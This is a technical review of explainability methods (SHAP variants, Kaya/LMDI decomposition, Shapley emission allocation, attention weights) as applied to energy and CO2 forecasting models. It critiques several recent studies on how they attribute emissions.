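*Deep learning model based prediction of vehicle CO2 emissions with eXplainable AI* (Alam, Tanim and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to predict vehicles' CO2 emissions per kilometre. The data come from a Canadian government dataset of 7,385 vehicles that lists each one's make, model, engine size, transmission, fuel type and fuel consumption. The network has three hidden layers and 281,601 weights, and it reached an R² of 0.9938 with an average error of about 2.6%. The top three inputs by SHAP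 were city, combined and highway fuel consumption.

Natural Resources Canada's *2017 Fuel Consumption Guide* states that CO2 emissions are directly proportional to the fuel a car burns, and that manufacturers derive the fuel ratings from emissions measured in laboratory driving tests. The 2007 edition instead estimated CO2 emissions from annual fuel use and fuel type. Either way, the model's input (fuel consumption) and its target (CO2 emissions) are two versions of one measurement.

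Readers can check this with the example values that Alam and colleagues print for three cars. At 2.3 kilograms of CO2 per litre of fuel, a car emits 23 grams of CO2 per kilometre for each litre it burns per 100 kilometres.

| City (L/100 km) | Highway | Combined | Combined × 23 | Listed CO2 (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 195.5 | 196 |
| 11.2 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 220.8 | 221 |
| 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 135.7 | 136 |

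(The paper has the highway and combined examples under each other's headings. The combined rating is 55% city and 45% highway, so it has to lie between the two.)

Multiplying fuel consumption by a single factor gives all three targets to the nearest gram. The factor varies slightly across years, and for three cars in the 2017 guide it is between 23.4 and 23.7. Other fuels need other factors. Alam and colleagues noticed that ethanol vehicles burned the most fuel without emitting proportionally more CO2, which is because ethanol has a lower emission factor. A short table of factors by fuel type would therefore do most of what the network does.

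The SHAP ranking is also hard to interpret because it splits fuel consumption over three columns. Alam and colleagues rank city consumption first in their text but combined consumption first in the caption of the same plot. They deleted a fourth column for the same quantity, the combined rating in miles per gallon, because it didn't match their conversion formula. But the formula was for US gallons, and their example values of 33, 29 and 48 are correct in imperial gallons.

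Other researchers have continued to use the same data. In Satya (2026), a random forest scored 0.9982 on 7,385 Canadian vehicles, and combined fuel consumption was again the dominant predictor. The paper presents this score as a new benchmark, but the model is approximating a multiplication, so the added accuracy has little value.

A car buyer or a regulator would more likely ask why some cars burn more fuel than others. The dataset can help answer that if the fuel columns are left out. Engine size has a correlation of 0.85 with CO2, so a linear fit on engine size alone would have an R² of about 0.72. A network trained on engine size, cylinders, transmission and vehicle class would presumably score between that and 0.99, but the explanation would be more useful.

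### Dividing up a formula on purpose

Energy analysts were using Shapley's rule on emissions long before anyone applied SHAP to a forecaster. They knew that they were dividing up a formula, and they chose the formula for that purpose. The usual one is the Kaya identity, which the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya set out in 1990:

$$\text{CO}_2 = \text{population} \times \frac{\text{GDP}}{\text{population}} \times \frac{\text{energy}}{\text{GDP}} \times \frac{\text{CO}_2}{\text{energy}}$$

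It is true by definition because everything on the right cancels except CO2. Analysts use it to divide a change in emissions between two years among the four factors.

Part of the change is hard to attribute because it belongs to no single factor, like the −10 Mt in the earlier example of electricity demand and carbon intensity. Older methods reported this part as a residual, which could be large. Albrecht, François and Schoors (2002), in *A Shapley Decomposition of Carbon Emissions Without Residuals*, removed the residual by applying Shapley's rule to an extended Kaya identity.

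The log-mean Divisia index method, or LMDI, also leaves no residual. It gives factor $x$ the amount

$$\Delta_x = \frac{C_1 - C_0}{\ln C_1 - \ln C_0}\,\ln\frac{x_1}{x_0}$$

where $C_0$ and $C_1$ are emissions in the two years and $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the factor's values. The fraction is a kind of average of the two emissions totals, 189.8 Mt for the 200 and 180 Mt of the earlier example. Demand rose by a fifth, so it gets 189.8 × ln 1.2 = +34.6 Mt (Shapley's rule gave +35), and carbon intensity gets −54.6 Mt (−55). LMDI needs one logarithm per factor, while Shapley's rule needs every order of adding the factors. This makes LMDI convenient for longer identities.

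The two methods usually agree closely when the changes are moderate. The next table is for an invented country whose emissions fall from 600 to 556 Mt.

| Factor | First year | Second year | Shapley (Mt) | LMDI (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 50 | 52 | +22.7 | +22.7 |
| GDP per person (dollars) | 40,000 | 44,000 | +55.2 | +55.1 |
| Energy per GDP (MJ per dollar) | 5.0 | 4.5 | −61.0 | −60.9 |
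| CO2 per energy (g per MJ) | 60 | 54 | −61.0 | −60.9 |
| Total (rounded) | | | −44.0 | −44.0 |

These attributions are exact in a way that SHAP values for a forecaster are not, because the analyst knows the formula and there is no trained model that might have learned something else. Holding a factor "out" means setting it to its value in the first year, so the analyst doesn't have to invent data. The analyst still has to choose the years, the factors and the rule for dividing the interaction among the factors.

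The choice of factors matters most. Suppose that one scenario halves CO2 per unit of energy by replacing coal with wind, and another does it by capturing half the carbon from its coal plants. The four-factor identity gives them the same result. In *Updated decomposition tools can help integrated assessment modelers better analyze and compare their results*, Koomey, Schmidt and colleagues describe software, released in August 2026, that can tell them apart. Its longer identity for the energy sector has seven factors:

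- population
- GDP per person
- final energy (the energy delivered to users) per unit of GDP
- primary energy (the energy content of the original sources) per unit of final energy
- the fossil share of primary energy
- carbon per unit of fossil energy
- the share of that carbon that reaches the atmosphere after capture

The software then adds emissions from land use, industrial processes and other gases, and subtracts carbon that biomass plants or direct air capture remove.

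The tools are meant for people who build and compare IAM scenarios, including contributors to the IPCC's seventh assessment. The earlier version, which Holmes Hummel began for a 2006 dissertation, ran in Excel, and modellers with automated Python workflows were reluctant to use it. The new package reads the standard IAM data format and, according to its *kaya-decomposition* page on PyPI, can compare two scenarios using LMDI. In *Exploring the black box*, Koomey, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) had already applied the longer identity with LMDI to two sets of scenarios that limit warming to about 1.5 °C, and found that final energy intensity was among the most important drivers of the reductions.

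A modeller can use such a table to spot implausible scenarios, such as one in which energy use per dollar falls too fast. The table doesn't show what a policy would achieve, because the factors affect one another. An efficiency programme that lowers energy use per dollar may also make people richer, and they may then buy more energy.

### Sharing a grid's emissions among its users

Shapley's rule can also divide emissions among power plants and consumers. In *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat every generator and load on a grid as a player, and the grid's emissions in one hour as the total to be divided. To find the emissions for a coalition, they remove all other players from a model of the grid and solve it again. This calculation, called an optimal power flow, finds the cheapest way for the remaining plants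 to meet the remaining demand within the limits of the plants and power lines.

Suppose a town needs 100 MWh. A coal plant can supply all of it at one tonne of CO2 per MWh, and a wind farm can supply 40 MWh. With all three present, emissions are 60 tonnes. Without the wind farm they are 100 tonnes, and without either the town or the coal plant they are zero. Averaging each one's effect on emissions over the six orders in which the three can be added gives the town 36.7 tonnes, the coal plant 36.7 and the wind farm −13.3, which add up to 60.

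Feng and colleagues' largest test grid, a 2,000-node model of Texas, has 1,951 players. For each hour, they sampled 100 million coalitions and used the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP. Solving the power flow for every sampled coalition would have taken more than two months on their machine.

The neural network replaces that optimisation. For each grid, Feng and colleagues solved 10 million power flows with different prices, demands, renewable output and coalitions, then trained a network to predict the emissions directly. The Texas network had an R² of 0.998, and allocating one hour's emissions took 3.17 minutes. A near-perfect score is reassuring here because the network only has to reproduce a known calculation quickly. On a small grid with 26 players, they could check the results against exact Shapley values, and the error was 0.64% for a single hour and 0.17% over two weeks. For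 Texas they could only calculate a theoretical error bound of 2.2%.

Over a simulated year in Texas, loads received 164.7% of the emissions, wind and solar −63.9%, coal plants 13.9% and gas plants −14.7%. Coal's share is small because when one coal plant is missing, other plants replace its output. Gas plants' share can be negative because they often replace coal.

These figures are precise, but they depend on a moral choice about who is responsible for emissions. Two of the existing methods that Feng and colleagues compare assign all the emissions to consumers, and a third splits them equally between generation and demand. Across the test grids, the three differ from the Shapley allocation by 45% to 97%. This gap is better evidence that the methods define responsibility differently than that the other methods are less fair, as Feng and colleagues conclude, because no measurement could show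 how much of a coal plant's CO2 "belongs" to the town it supplies. The calculation also keeps the plants' prices and the power lines fixed, so it does not predict what would happen if a large consumer left the grid.

### Choosing the inputs

An emissions attribution is informative when the same inputs could have occurred with different emissions. This rules out inputs that contain the target, such as total greenhouse gases, and ratios calculated from it, such as CO2 per person when population is also an input. It also rules out fuel use from the same year, unless the analyst only wants to fill gaps in the statistics. Weather, fuel prices, income, the stock of power plants and engine size all meet this condition.

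Attributions to past values aren't circular, even when the target is calculated from the same quantities. The carbon-intensity forecaster for Australian states receives renewable and non-renewable generation, which are used to calculate carbon intensity, but only for the previous 24 hours, so it still has to forecast. However, an attribution to yesterday's generation may show little more than that one day resembles the next.

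Where an analyst can't avoid using fuel data, the baseline for judging the model should be the sum of each fuel's consumption multiplied by its emission factor, as a random walk is the baseline for carbon prices. If a network can't beat that sum, it has learned nothing to explain beyond the calculation itself.

It is better for the network to forecast only how much fuel a country will burn, and for the analyst to multiply the result by the emission factors. Suppose the network forecasts 100 PJ less coal than the baseline, and SHAP attributes 60 PJ of the fall to new wind farms and 40 PJ to a higher gas supply. Multiplying by coal's factor of 95 kt of CO2 per PJ turns these into −5.7 and −3.8 Mt of CO2, with no further approximation. The analyst can then add the CO2 from the extra gas, calculated the same way, which an explanation of the coal forecast alone would miss.

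## Correlated inputs and the two ways of removing one

The value SHAP substitutes for a missing input matters most when inputs are correlated, as they nearly always are in energy data.

### Why energy inputs move together

Solar output varies with the time of day because it depends on daylight. In *Correlations Matter in Explanations for Energy Systems*, Nikoltchovska, Pütz and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.69 between solar generation and the cosine of the time of day in German data for 2024. The cosine runs from 1 at midnight to −1 at noon.

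Electricity markets also create correlations, because they call on the cheapest plants first and plants with similar costs tend to run at the same times. Across continental Europe, the hourly outputs of lignite and hard coal plants correlate at 0.86, and each correlates with gas at about 0.7. Weather is another common cause. One heatwave can bring sunshine, high temperatures and high demand to several regions at once. In yearly national data, the usual cause is growth. Population, GDP and energy use can rise together for decades, and then almost any of them can stand in for the others.

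Overlap between inputs helps a forecasting model, because one input can make up for noise in another, but it makes the forecast harder to explain. For example, to explain a 4 a.m. forecast from a model that uses solar output and time of day, the software might replace solar output with the value from a randomly chosen past hour. It may then run the model on 10 gigawatts of solar power at 4 a.m., which cannot happen.

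### Marginal and conditional sampling

Marginal sampling accepts such combinations. Conditional sampling avoids them by using only values that fit the inputs still present. The two rules give different forecasts for a coalition $S$:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the actual values of the inputs in the coalition and $X_{\bar S}$ for the missing inputs, which vary from case to case. Marginal sampling averages the model's output over all past values of the missing inputs, while conditional sampling averages only over those that occur with $x_S$.

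An invented grid shows the difference. Half of its hours are at 4 a.m., with no solar output, and half are at noon, with 20 gigawatts. Forecaster A uses only solar output, and predicts fossil generation as 50 gigawatts minus that output. Forecaster B uses only the time of day, and predicts 50 gigawatts at 4 a.m. and 30 at noon. The two agree in every hour of the data. Both forecast 50 gigawatts at 4 a.m., which is 10 above their average forecast of 40.

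| Forecaster | Sampling | Solar output (GW) | Time of day (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (uses solar output) | Marginal | +10 | 0 |
| A (uses solar output) | Conditional | +5 | +5 |
| B (uses the clock) | Marginal | 0 | +10 |
| B (uses the clock) | Conditional | +5 | +5 |

For forecaster A, marginal sampling assigns the clock no credit, because fixing the time at 4 a.m. while solar output varies freely leaves the average forecast at 40 gigawatts. Under conditional sampling, a time of 4 a.m. implies zero solar output, so fixing the time alone raises the average forecast to 50. Whichever input is fixed first gets all 10 gigawatts of credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each input 5.

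Only marginal sampling distinguishes the two forecasters. The difference could matter a lot during a total eclipse at noon, when A would correctly forecast 50 gigawatts and B would forecast 30. Conditional sampling gives the same result for both because it uses only forecasts for situations that occur in the data. It does show that solar output and the clock carry the same information on this grid.

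According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, the two rules agree only when the inputs are independent. Many papers call marginal sampling "interventional" and conditional sampling "observational". "Interventional" is an unfortunate name in policy work, because the method changes only the model's inputs and nothing on the grid.

### The Karlsruhe experiments

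Nikoltchovska and colleagues tested how much the choice matters. They generated data from the formula $y = x_1 + 2x_2$ plus a little noise, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ independent. A third input, $x_3$, was not in the formula, but they correlated it with $x_2$, raising the correlation in steps from 0.1 to 0.9. They trained linear regressions and boosted trees on 1,000 to 100,000 cases, and all the models had an R² above 0.95. They expressed each input's average absolute SHAP value as a share of the total.

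For the linear model, the marginal methods gave shares of about 0.33 to $x_1$, 0.66 to $x_2$ and at most 0.01 to $x_3$ at every level of correlation, which match the coefficients of 1, 2 and 0. With the SHAP package's version for linear models that accounts for correlation, $x_2$'s share fell from about 0.66 to 0.39 as the correlation rose, and $x_3$'s share rose from about 0.03 to between 0.28 and 0.29.

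For normally distributed inputs, a short calculation gives the same result. If $x_3$ is known before $x_2$, the best guess for $x_2$ is $\rho x_3$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so the forecast moves by $2\rho x_3$. If $x_2$ is already known, $x_3$ adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives

$$\phi_3 = \rho x_3, \qquad \phi_2 = 2x_2 - \rho x_3, \qquad \phi_1 = x_1$$

At $\rho = 0.9$ the shares are 0.29 for $x_3$, 0.40 for $x_2$ and 0.32 for $x_1$. A correct conditional method has to produce this shift, so it is not an estimation error.

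The boosted trees had a harder formula to learn, with an added term $x_1 x_2$. Their shares moved far less with correlation, whichever method Nikoltchovska and colleagues used. This doesn't show that explanations of trees are safer, because none of the methods for trees sampled conditionally. Path-dependent Tree SHAP, which fills in missing inputs from the counts of training cases on each branch, is supposed to allow for correlation, but it gave the steadiest shares. The trees mostly split on $x_2$, which predicts better than $x_3$, so $x_3$ rarely appears on a branch and can receive little credit. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, had also warned that this method's estimates of conditional values are often severely biased.

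The Karlsruhe group also tried removing inputs by retraining a separate model for every subset of inputs. On the linear formula, the results resembled those from conditional sampling. On the non-linear formula, retraining gave $x_3$ substantial credit even when $x_3$ was unrelated to $x_2$, probably because the retrained trees were fitting noise, and the group dropped the method from the rest of the study.

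The test on real data used hourly figures for continental Europe from 2020 to 2024. The target was total fossil generation, the sum of gas, hard coal, lignite and coal gas. The inputs were those four series along with oil, solar generation and load. Added noise, equal to 5% of the target's standard deviation, imitated measurement error. Because the target is a sum of four of the inputs, the explanations could be checked against a correct answer.

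The marginal methods credited gas, hard coal and lignite, and gave almost no credit to solar and load, which are not part of the target sum. They also gave almost none to coal gas, although it is part of the sum. Every megawatt-hour counts equally in the target, so coal gas presumably scored low because its output varies little.

For the linear model, the correlation-aware method assigned less credit to gas and hard coal and more to solar, load and oil. An economic reason is that solar power costs almost nothing to run, so on sunny days it pushes fossil plants out of the market, and gas plants in particular adjust their output to the remaining demand. For the boosted trees, path-dependent Tree SHAP again gave nearly the same results as the marginal version.

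### True to the model or true to the data

Marginal and conditional sampling are both defensible because they answer different questions. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes marginal sampling as true to the model and conditional sampling as true to the data, and reports one experiment supporting each.

In the first experiment, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default on loans, then imagined applicants who wanted to lower their predicted risk. Each applicant changed up to ten inputs to their average values, starting with the ones that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. With the conditional ranking, some applicants changed inputs that only correlate with those the model uses, which does not affect its output.

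In the second, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and discard the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking because it also credited genes that the lasso had discarded. The marginal ranking improved when they used an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated inputs. Marginal attributions therefore depend on how the training method distributes weight among similar inputs, even when the forecasts are equally good.

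Marginal sampling is suited to finding out which inputs a model used. A control room needs this method to learn whether a broken sunlight sensor would affect its forecasts. Conditional sampling is suited to studying relationships in the data, such as which of several weather stations carry information about wind output. It can credit an input that the model never received, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues showed with a mortality model trained without body mass index. A high conditional value for solar therefore does not show that a forecaster relies on solar data.

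Neither kind shows what would change if someone acted, which is the third question. In the European data, conditional sampling credits solar in a model of fossil generation. More solar power probably would reduce fossil generation, but the method would credit any correlated series in the same way, including one with no effect on fossil generation.

Some researchers don't accept that the choice should depend on the purpose. Jullum and colleagues consider marginal values misleading when inputs are strongly dependent, because the model's output for implausible combinations has little practical relevance. This matters even to someone who only wants to know what the model used. A linear model's output is predictable for 10 gigawatts of solar power at 4 a.m., but a neural network's output for such a case, which never occurs in its training data, could be almost anything. Marginal sampling averages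 that output into the attribution. The objection to conditional values is that they credit inputs the model doesn't use. For a forecaster already in use, this fault seems worse, since it can hide the kind of difference that separates forecasters A and B.

### What is available for neural networks

Nikoltchovska and colleagues point out that the standard SHAP package has no practical conditional method for non-linear models, so its users get marginal attributions whatever question they are asking. Their experiments covered only linear models and boosted trees, but the same limit applies to neural networks, since KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP both sample marginally. *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability* (2026), a study of quantum states, explains that DeepSHAP takes all the missing values from one past case at a time. These values are consistent with one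 another, but they may not be consistent with the inputs that remain.

The size of this gap for neural energy forecasters is largely unknown. The closest evidence compares SHAPformer with an ordinary transformer, but the two differ in more than the rule for removing inputs, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in their explanations came from the rule.

Conditional estimators exist outside the standard package. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) proposes several ways to estimate the likely values of the other inputs given the known ones. One assumes a normal distribution, and another gives more weight to past cases that resemble the present one. A different approach trains a regression to predict the model's output from the known inputs alone, which avoids sampling. In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating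 Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), Olsen and colleagues recommend the distribution-based methods when the analyst can specify the data's distribution almost correctly. The regressions are often slow to train, but then produce explanations quickly.

The shapr software offers these methods in R and, through a wrapper, in Python. The wrapper accepts Keras networks directly and other models through a user-written prediction function. The shapr function for explaining forecasts several steps ahead is available only in R.

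A newer estimator uses TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables that needs no retraining for a new dataset. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used it to estimate other models' predictions with some inputs hidden. They scored each method by the average squared difference between these estimates and the models' full predictions, so lower is better. On abalone measurements, whose seven inputs had an average correlation of 0.89, marginal sampling scored 8.68 and TabPFN 1.14. On census data with an average correlation of 0.06, marginal sampling scored 0.041 and TabPFN 0.029.

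The score measures closeness to the conditional value, which marginal sampling is not designed to estimate, so 8.68 shows how far apart the two rules can be, not that marginal sampling estimates its own target poorly. TabPFN did best on smooth models and slightly worse than tree-based estimators on forests and boosted trees. That is promising for neural networks, which are usually smooth, but the experiments did not include any.

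Nikoltchovska and colleagues call proper conditional sampling for non-linear models computationally intractable. That is still true for large sets of inputs, but their European data had only seven inputs, and so 128 coalitions. With that many coalitions, explaining TabPFN's predictions for 1,044 abalone took 33 seconds on a graphics processor. A conditional explanation of the boosted trees was probably feasible, and it would have shown whether solar gets more credit in that model too.

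However, computing time grows quickly with the number of inputs. The fastest TabPFN settings took about 11 hours on the census data, which had 14 inputs. At the same time per coalition, evaluating every coalition of the 21 inputs in the Porto solar forecaster would take about two months, so an analyst would have to sample them. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), shapr also doesn't provide confidence intervals with proven coverage for its conditional importances. The paper derives such intervals for global rankings.

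### Grouping the inputs

Another remedy is to give inputs that always move together a single share of the credit. In *groupShapley* (2021), Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas treat any group of inputs as one player, as WindowSHAP does with a window of time. Sorting 50 inputs into five groups cuts the number of coalitions by a factor of more than ten trillion.

In the Karlsruhe formula, grouping $x_2$ and $x_3$ removes the disagreement. The group gets exactly $2x_2$ under both kinds of sampling and at every level of correlation, because neither input is related to $x_1$. European power data do not divide so cleanly, since lignite moves with hard coal, both move with gas, and gas follows the demand left after solar. A group large enough to be independent of the rest might contain nearly every input, and its attribution would then give little information.

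Analysts often estimate a group's Shapley value by adding up the SHAP values of its inputs. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas proved that this sum equals the group's own Shapley value if the groups are independent and the model has no interactions between them. In simulations with ten inputs, the gap between the sum and the true group value grew with correlation for linear models. For models with non-linear interactions between groups, the gap was large even when the inputs were independent.

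Partition SHAP, part of the SHAP package, builds a tree of nested groups, usually by clustering correlated inputs. It divides the forecast between the largest groups first and then within each of them. The results are Owen values, which are averaged only over orders in which the members of a group are added one after another. According to the SHAP documentation, a group gets the same credit it would get as a single input. With an evenly balanced tree, the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of inputs instead of doubling with each new one.

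On the European data, Partition SHAP gave nearly the same values as the marginal methods. This was a weak test because the target was a sum. In a sum, each input changes the forecast by the same amount regardless of the order in which the inputs are introduced, so grouping them cannot change the values under marginal sampling. The clustering diagram was more informative because it placed load next to gas generation, a sign that the model could have used one in place of the other.

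### How much of carbon intensity is due to weather?

In *Quantifying Weather's Share in Dynamic Grid Emission Factors via SHAP* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained boosted trees on more than 5,000 hours of grid carbon intensity data from a large Chinese city, from August 2024 to February 2025. The inputs were six weather variables, the month, the day of the week, and the longitude and latitude. They calculated weather's share by dividing the total size of the weather inputs' SHAP values by the total for all inputs, which gave 21.64%. The month's share was 69.24% and the day of the week's was 9.12%.

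They describe the result as the share of hourly variation in carbon intensity that weather explains, but it is a share of SHAP values, which is a different quantity. In the Karlsruhe formula, $x_1$ has a third of the SHAP total but accounts for a fifth of the variance of $x_1 + 2x_2$.

The bigger problem is that they count the month as a non-weather input, although months differ largely because of the weather. If the month were in the weather group, the share would be 90.88%. The data also cover only seven months, so each month appears once, and the month input may reflect anything else that changed at the same time, such as fuel prices or a plant closing for repairs.

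Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the month is a proxy for the usual climate, and say they want to measure what current weather adds to the seasonal pattern. SHAP does not measure that, because it averages over all orders of adding the inputs, including those in which the weather comes before the month. An invented model that forecasts carbon intensity as $2m + t$, where $m$ is a seasonal index and $t$ is temperature, shows how much this can matter. Both inputs have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9.

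| Rule for dividing the forecast | Temperature's share |
|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 33% |
| Conditional sampling, both orders averaged | 47% |
| Conditional sampling, season always first | 13% |
| Conditional sampling, temperature always first | 76% |

The model, the data and the forecasts are the same in every row. The third row comes closest to the stated aim. Real data can behave similarly, as Jullum and colleagues found when they explained a model of daily bicycle rentals under several rules. When season had to come before weather, season often got large values and temperature got almost no credit. When they averaged over all orders, temperature got more credit and season's values shrank towards zero, especially under marginal sampling.

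Other choices in the weather study also affect the weather share. The model has no input for the hour of the day, so sunlight and temperature are its main indicators of day or night. They probably receive credit for daily routines in demand, which would inflate the weather share. Zhang, Li and colleagues also report a strong interaction between temperature and month, so the sum of the weather inputs' Shapley values need not equal the Shapley value of weather as a group. They don't say which version of Tree SHAP they used.

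Some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile with the data. The study gives a weather share of 18.7% for spring, which it defines as March to May, but the data run from August to February. The test R² of 0.923 is also puzzling, because the month was by far the model's most important input. Training on the first 70% of the hours would have ended in late December, so February would have appeared only in the test period.

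Zhang, Li and colleagues resampled the data to get a 95% confidence interval of 21.1% to 22.2% for the 21.64% share. The interval accounts for which hours happened to be in the sample, but not for the decision to count the month as non-weather, the omission of the hour of the day or the rule for removing inputs. Any of these could move the share by much more than half a percentage point. They also suggest that grid operators monitor the share in real time and issue a warning when it passes 30%. But in the invented model, changing the rule for removing inputs moves the share from 13% to 76% with no change in the weather.

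## Attention weights and forecasters built to be readable

SHAP requires an analyst to decide how to remove an input, and that decision can change the result more than the model does. Some forecasting models seem to make that decision unnecessary because they compute numbers that already look like an explanation. A transformer calculates attention weights as part of every forecast, and an additive model sums parts that an engineer can plot separately.

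### How attention works

A transformer represents each time step as a list of numbers, or vector. From these vectors it computes a query for the hour it is working on, plus a key and a value for each hour it can draw on. The dot product of the query and a key (multiply the matching numbers and add up) gives that hour a score, which the model divides by the square root of the vectors' length $d$. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

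$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Suppose a model forecasts the 6 p.m. load from three earlier hours. The query is (2, 0, 1, 1), so $d$ is 4 and the model divides each dot product by $\sqrt{d} = 2$. Each value is a single number to keep the sum short.

| Earlier hour | Key | Dot product | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
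|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. yesterday | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Noon today | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 6 a.m. today | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 3.0 | 0.27 |

The output is 0.39, and 70% of it comes from 6 a.m., because its value is much larger. A heat map of the weights would instead suggest that the model relied on 6 p.m. yesterday, which has two thirds of the weight. If all three values had been 0.4, the output would have been 0.4 with any weights.

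Real transformers make the weights even harder to read because they run several attention calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values. They also usually apply attention to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed, so a large weight on 6 p.m. may be a weight on information from the whole evening.

### The Temporal Fusion Transformer

*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) presents a forecaster designed with these problems in mind, which produces two sets of weights for people to read.

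At each time step, a small network gives each input variable a variable-selection weight, based on the vectors of all the variables and a summary of fixed facts such as the customer's identity. The model then multiplies each variable's vector by its weight and adds up the results. Fixed facts, past inputs and inputs known in advance have separate sets of weights, and each set adds up to 1.

The attention weights concern time. Lim and colleagues point out that when every head has its own values, the weights alone don't indicate importance. Their heads therefore share one set of values, and the model averages the heads' weights:

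$$\tilde H = \Bigl\{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{h=1}^{m} A_h\Bigr\}\, V W_V$$

where $A_h$ contains the weights of head $h$, $m$ is the number of heads and $V W_V$ holds the shared values. If one head gives an hour a weight of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, its weight in the model is exactly 0.5. That leaves a single weight for each past hour and each forecast hour.

One of their tests used the hourly electricity use of 370 customers, with a week of history to forecast the next day. These are the median variable-selection weights:

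| Input | Past hours | Hours to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hour of day | 0.462 | 0.738 |
| Electricity use | 0.359 | not yet known |
| Day of week | 0.099 | 0.124 |
| Time index (hours since the start of the data) | 0.077 | 0.137 |

The customer's identity had a weight of 1.000 only because there were no other fixed facts to share the weight. The hour of day has a larger weight in the right-hand column partly because electricity use is missing there and takes no share. Weights from different sets are therefore not comparable.

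Lim and colleagues propose using the weights to find the important variables, find lasting patterns in time, and spot unusual periods. For electricity, attention peaked at daily intervals. For the volatility of the S&P 500 share index, they measured how far each day's attention pattern was from the average, and the distance rose sharply around the 2008 financial crisis. They suggest that experts can check such patterns against their own knowledge.

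The model was also accurate, with a loss of 0.055 for its median forecasts on the electricity data, against 0.059 for the next best model. When Lim and colleagues replaced the attention weights with a fixed table learned in training, accuracy generally fell, so weights that vary from case to case help the forecasts.

None of this tests whether the weights match what a forecast depends on. An LSTM mixes information from neighbouring hours before the sequence reaches the attention layer. A skip connection also carries the LSTM's output around the attention layer, and learned gates control how much the attention layer adds. A forecast could therefore depend mostly on the skip connection even if the attention weights showed a clear daily pattern.

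### A dispute from language models

In 2019, researchers who worked on text began to dispute whether attention weights explain a model. Most of their models were LSTMs that had an attention layer near the end and classified documents such as film reviews.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They found little agreement, and little change in the predictions when the weights were different. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 across the datasets in the LSTM models, and from 0.50 to 0.79 in simpler models that didn't mix neighbouring words.

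Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but weights that highlighted "was" instead gave almost the same prediction. In other cases, changing the weights did change the prediction. This happened with records of patients whom the model classed as diabetic, probably because those predictions depended on a few words. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients are not ground truth, and that the trained model might never produce the weights they had constructed.

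Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether attention identifies the important inputs to the attention layer itself, which is an easier test to pass. They set weights to zero in trained classifiers, rescaled the others, and checked whether the decision changed. For 84% to 90% of documents in one family of models, the decision stayed the same whether they removed the most-attended sentence or a random one. They also removed items in order of importance, ranked by attention or by gradient, until the decision changed. In every model that mixed information across words, documents where the gradient ranking changed the decision sooner outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

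Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the alternative attention weights that Jain and Wallace constructed. A model computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the model, so replacing them separately for each document allows too much freedom. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

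One of the four tests they proposed set all the weights equal. On two news datasets, the classifier then scored almost as well as before (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them). The model didn't need attention there, so the weights couldn't explain much. Another test trained eight copies of the model from different random seeds, to see how much the weights vary with the seed alone. A third put the weights into a much simpler network that handled each word on its own. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.753 with the original model's weights and 0.404 with equal weights, which suggests that the original weights contain useful information about the words.

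In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new model to make the same predictions with different attention weights. On the diabetes data, it matched the original's score of 0.775 with clearly different weights. The differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had constructed, and the new weights usually did badly in the simple network. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model depends on the kind of explanation people want: a plausible one, which makes sense to a reader, or a faithful one, which matches the model's computation. They advised caution to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in attention.

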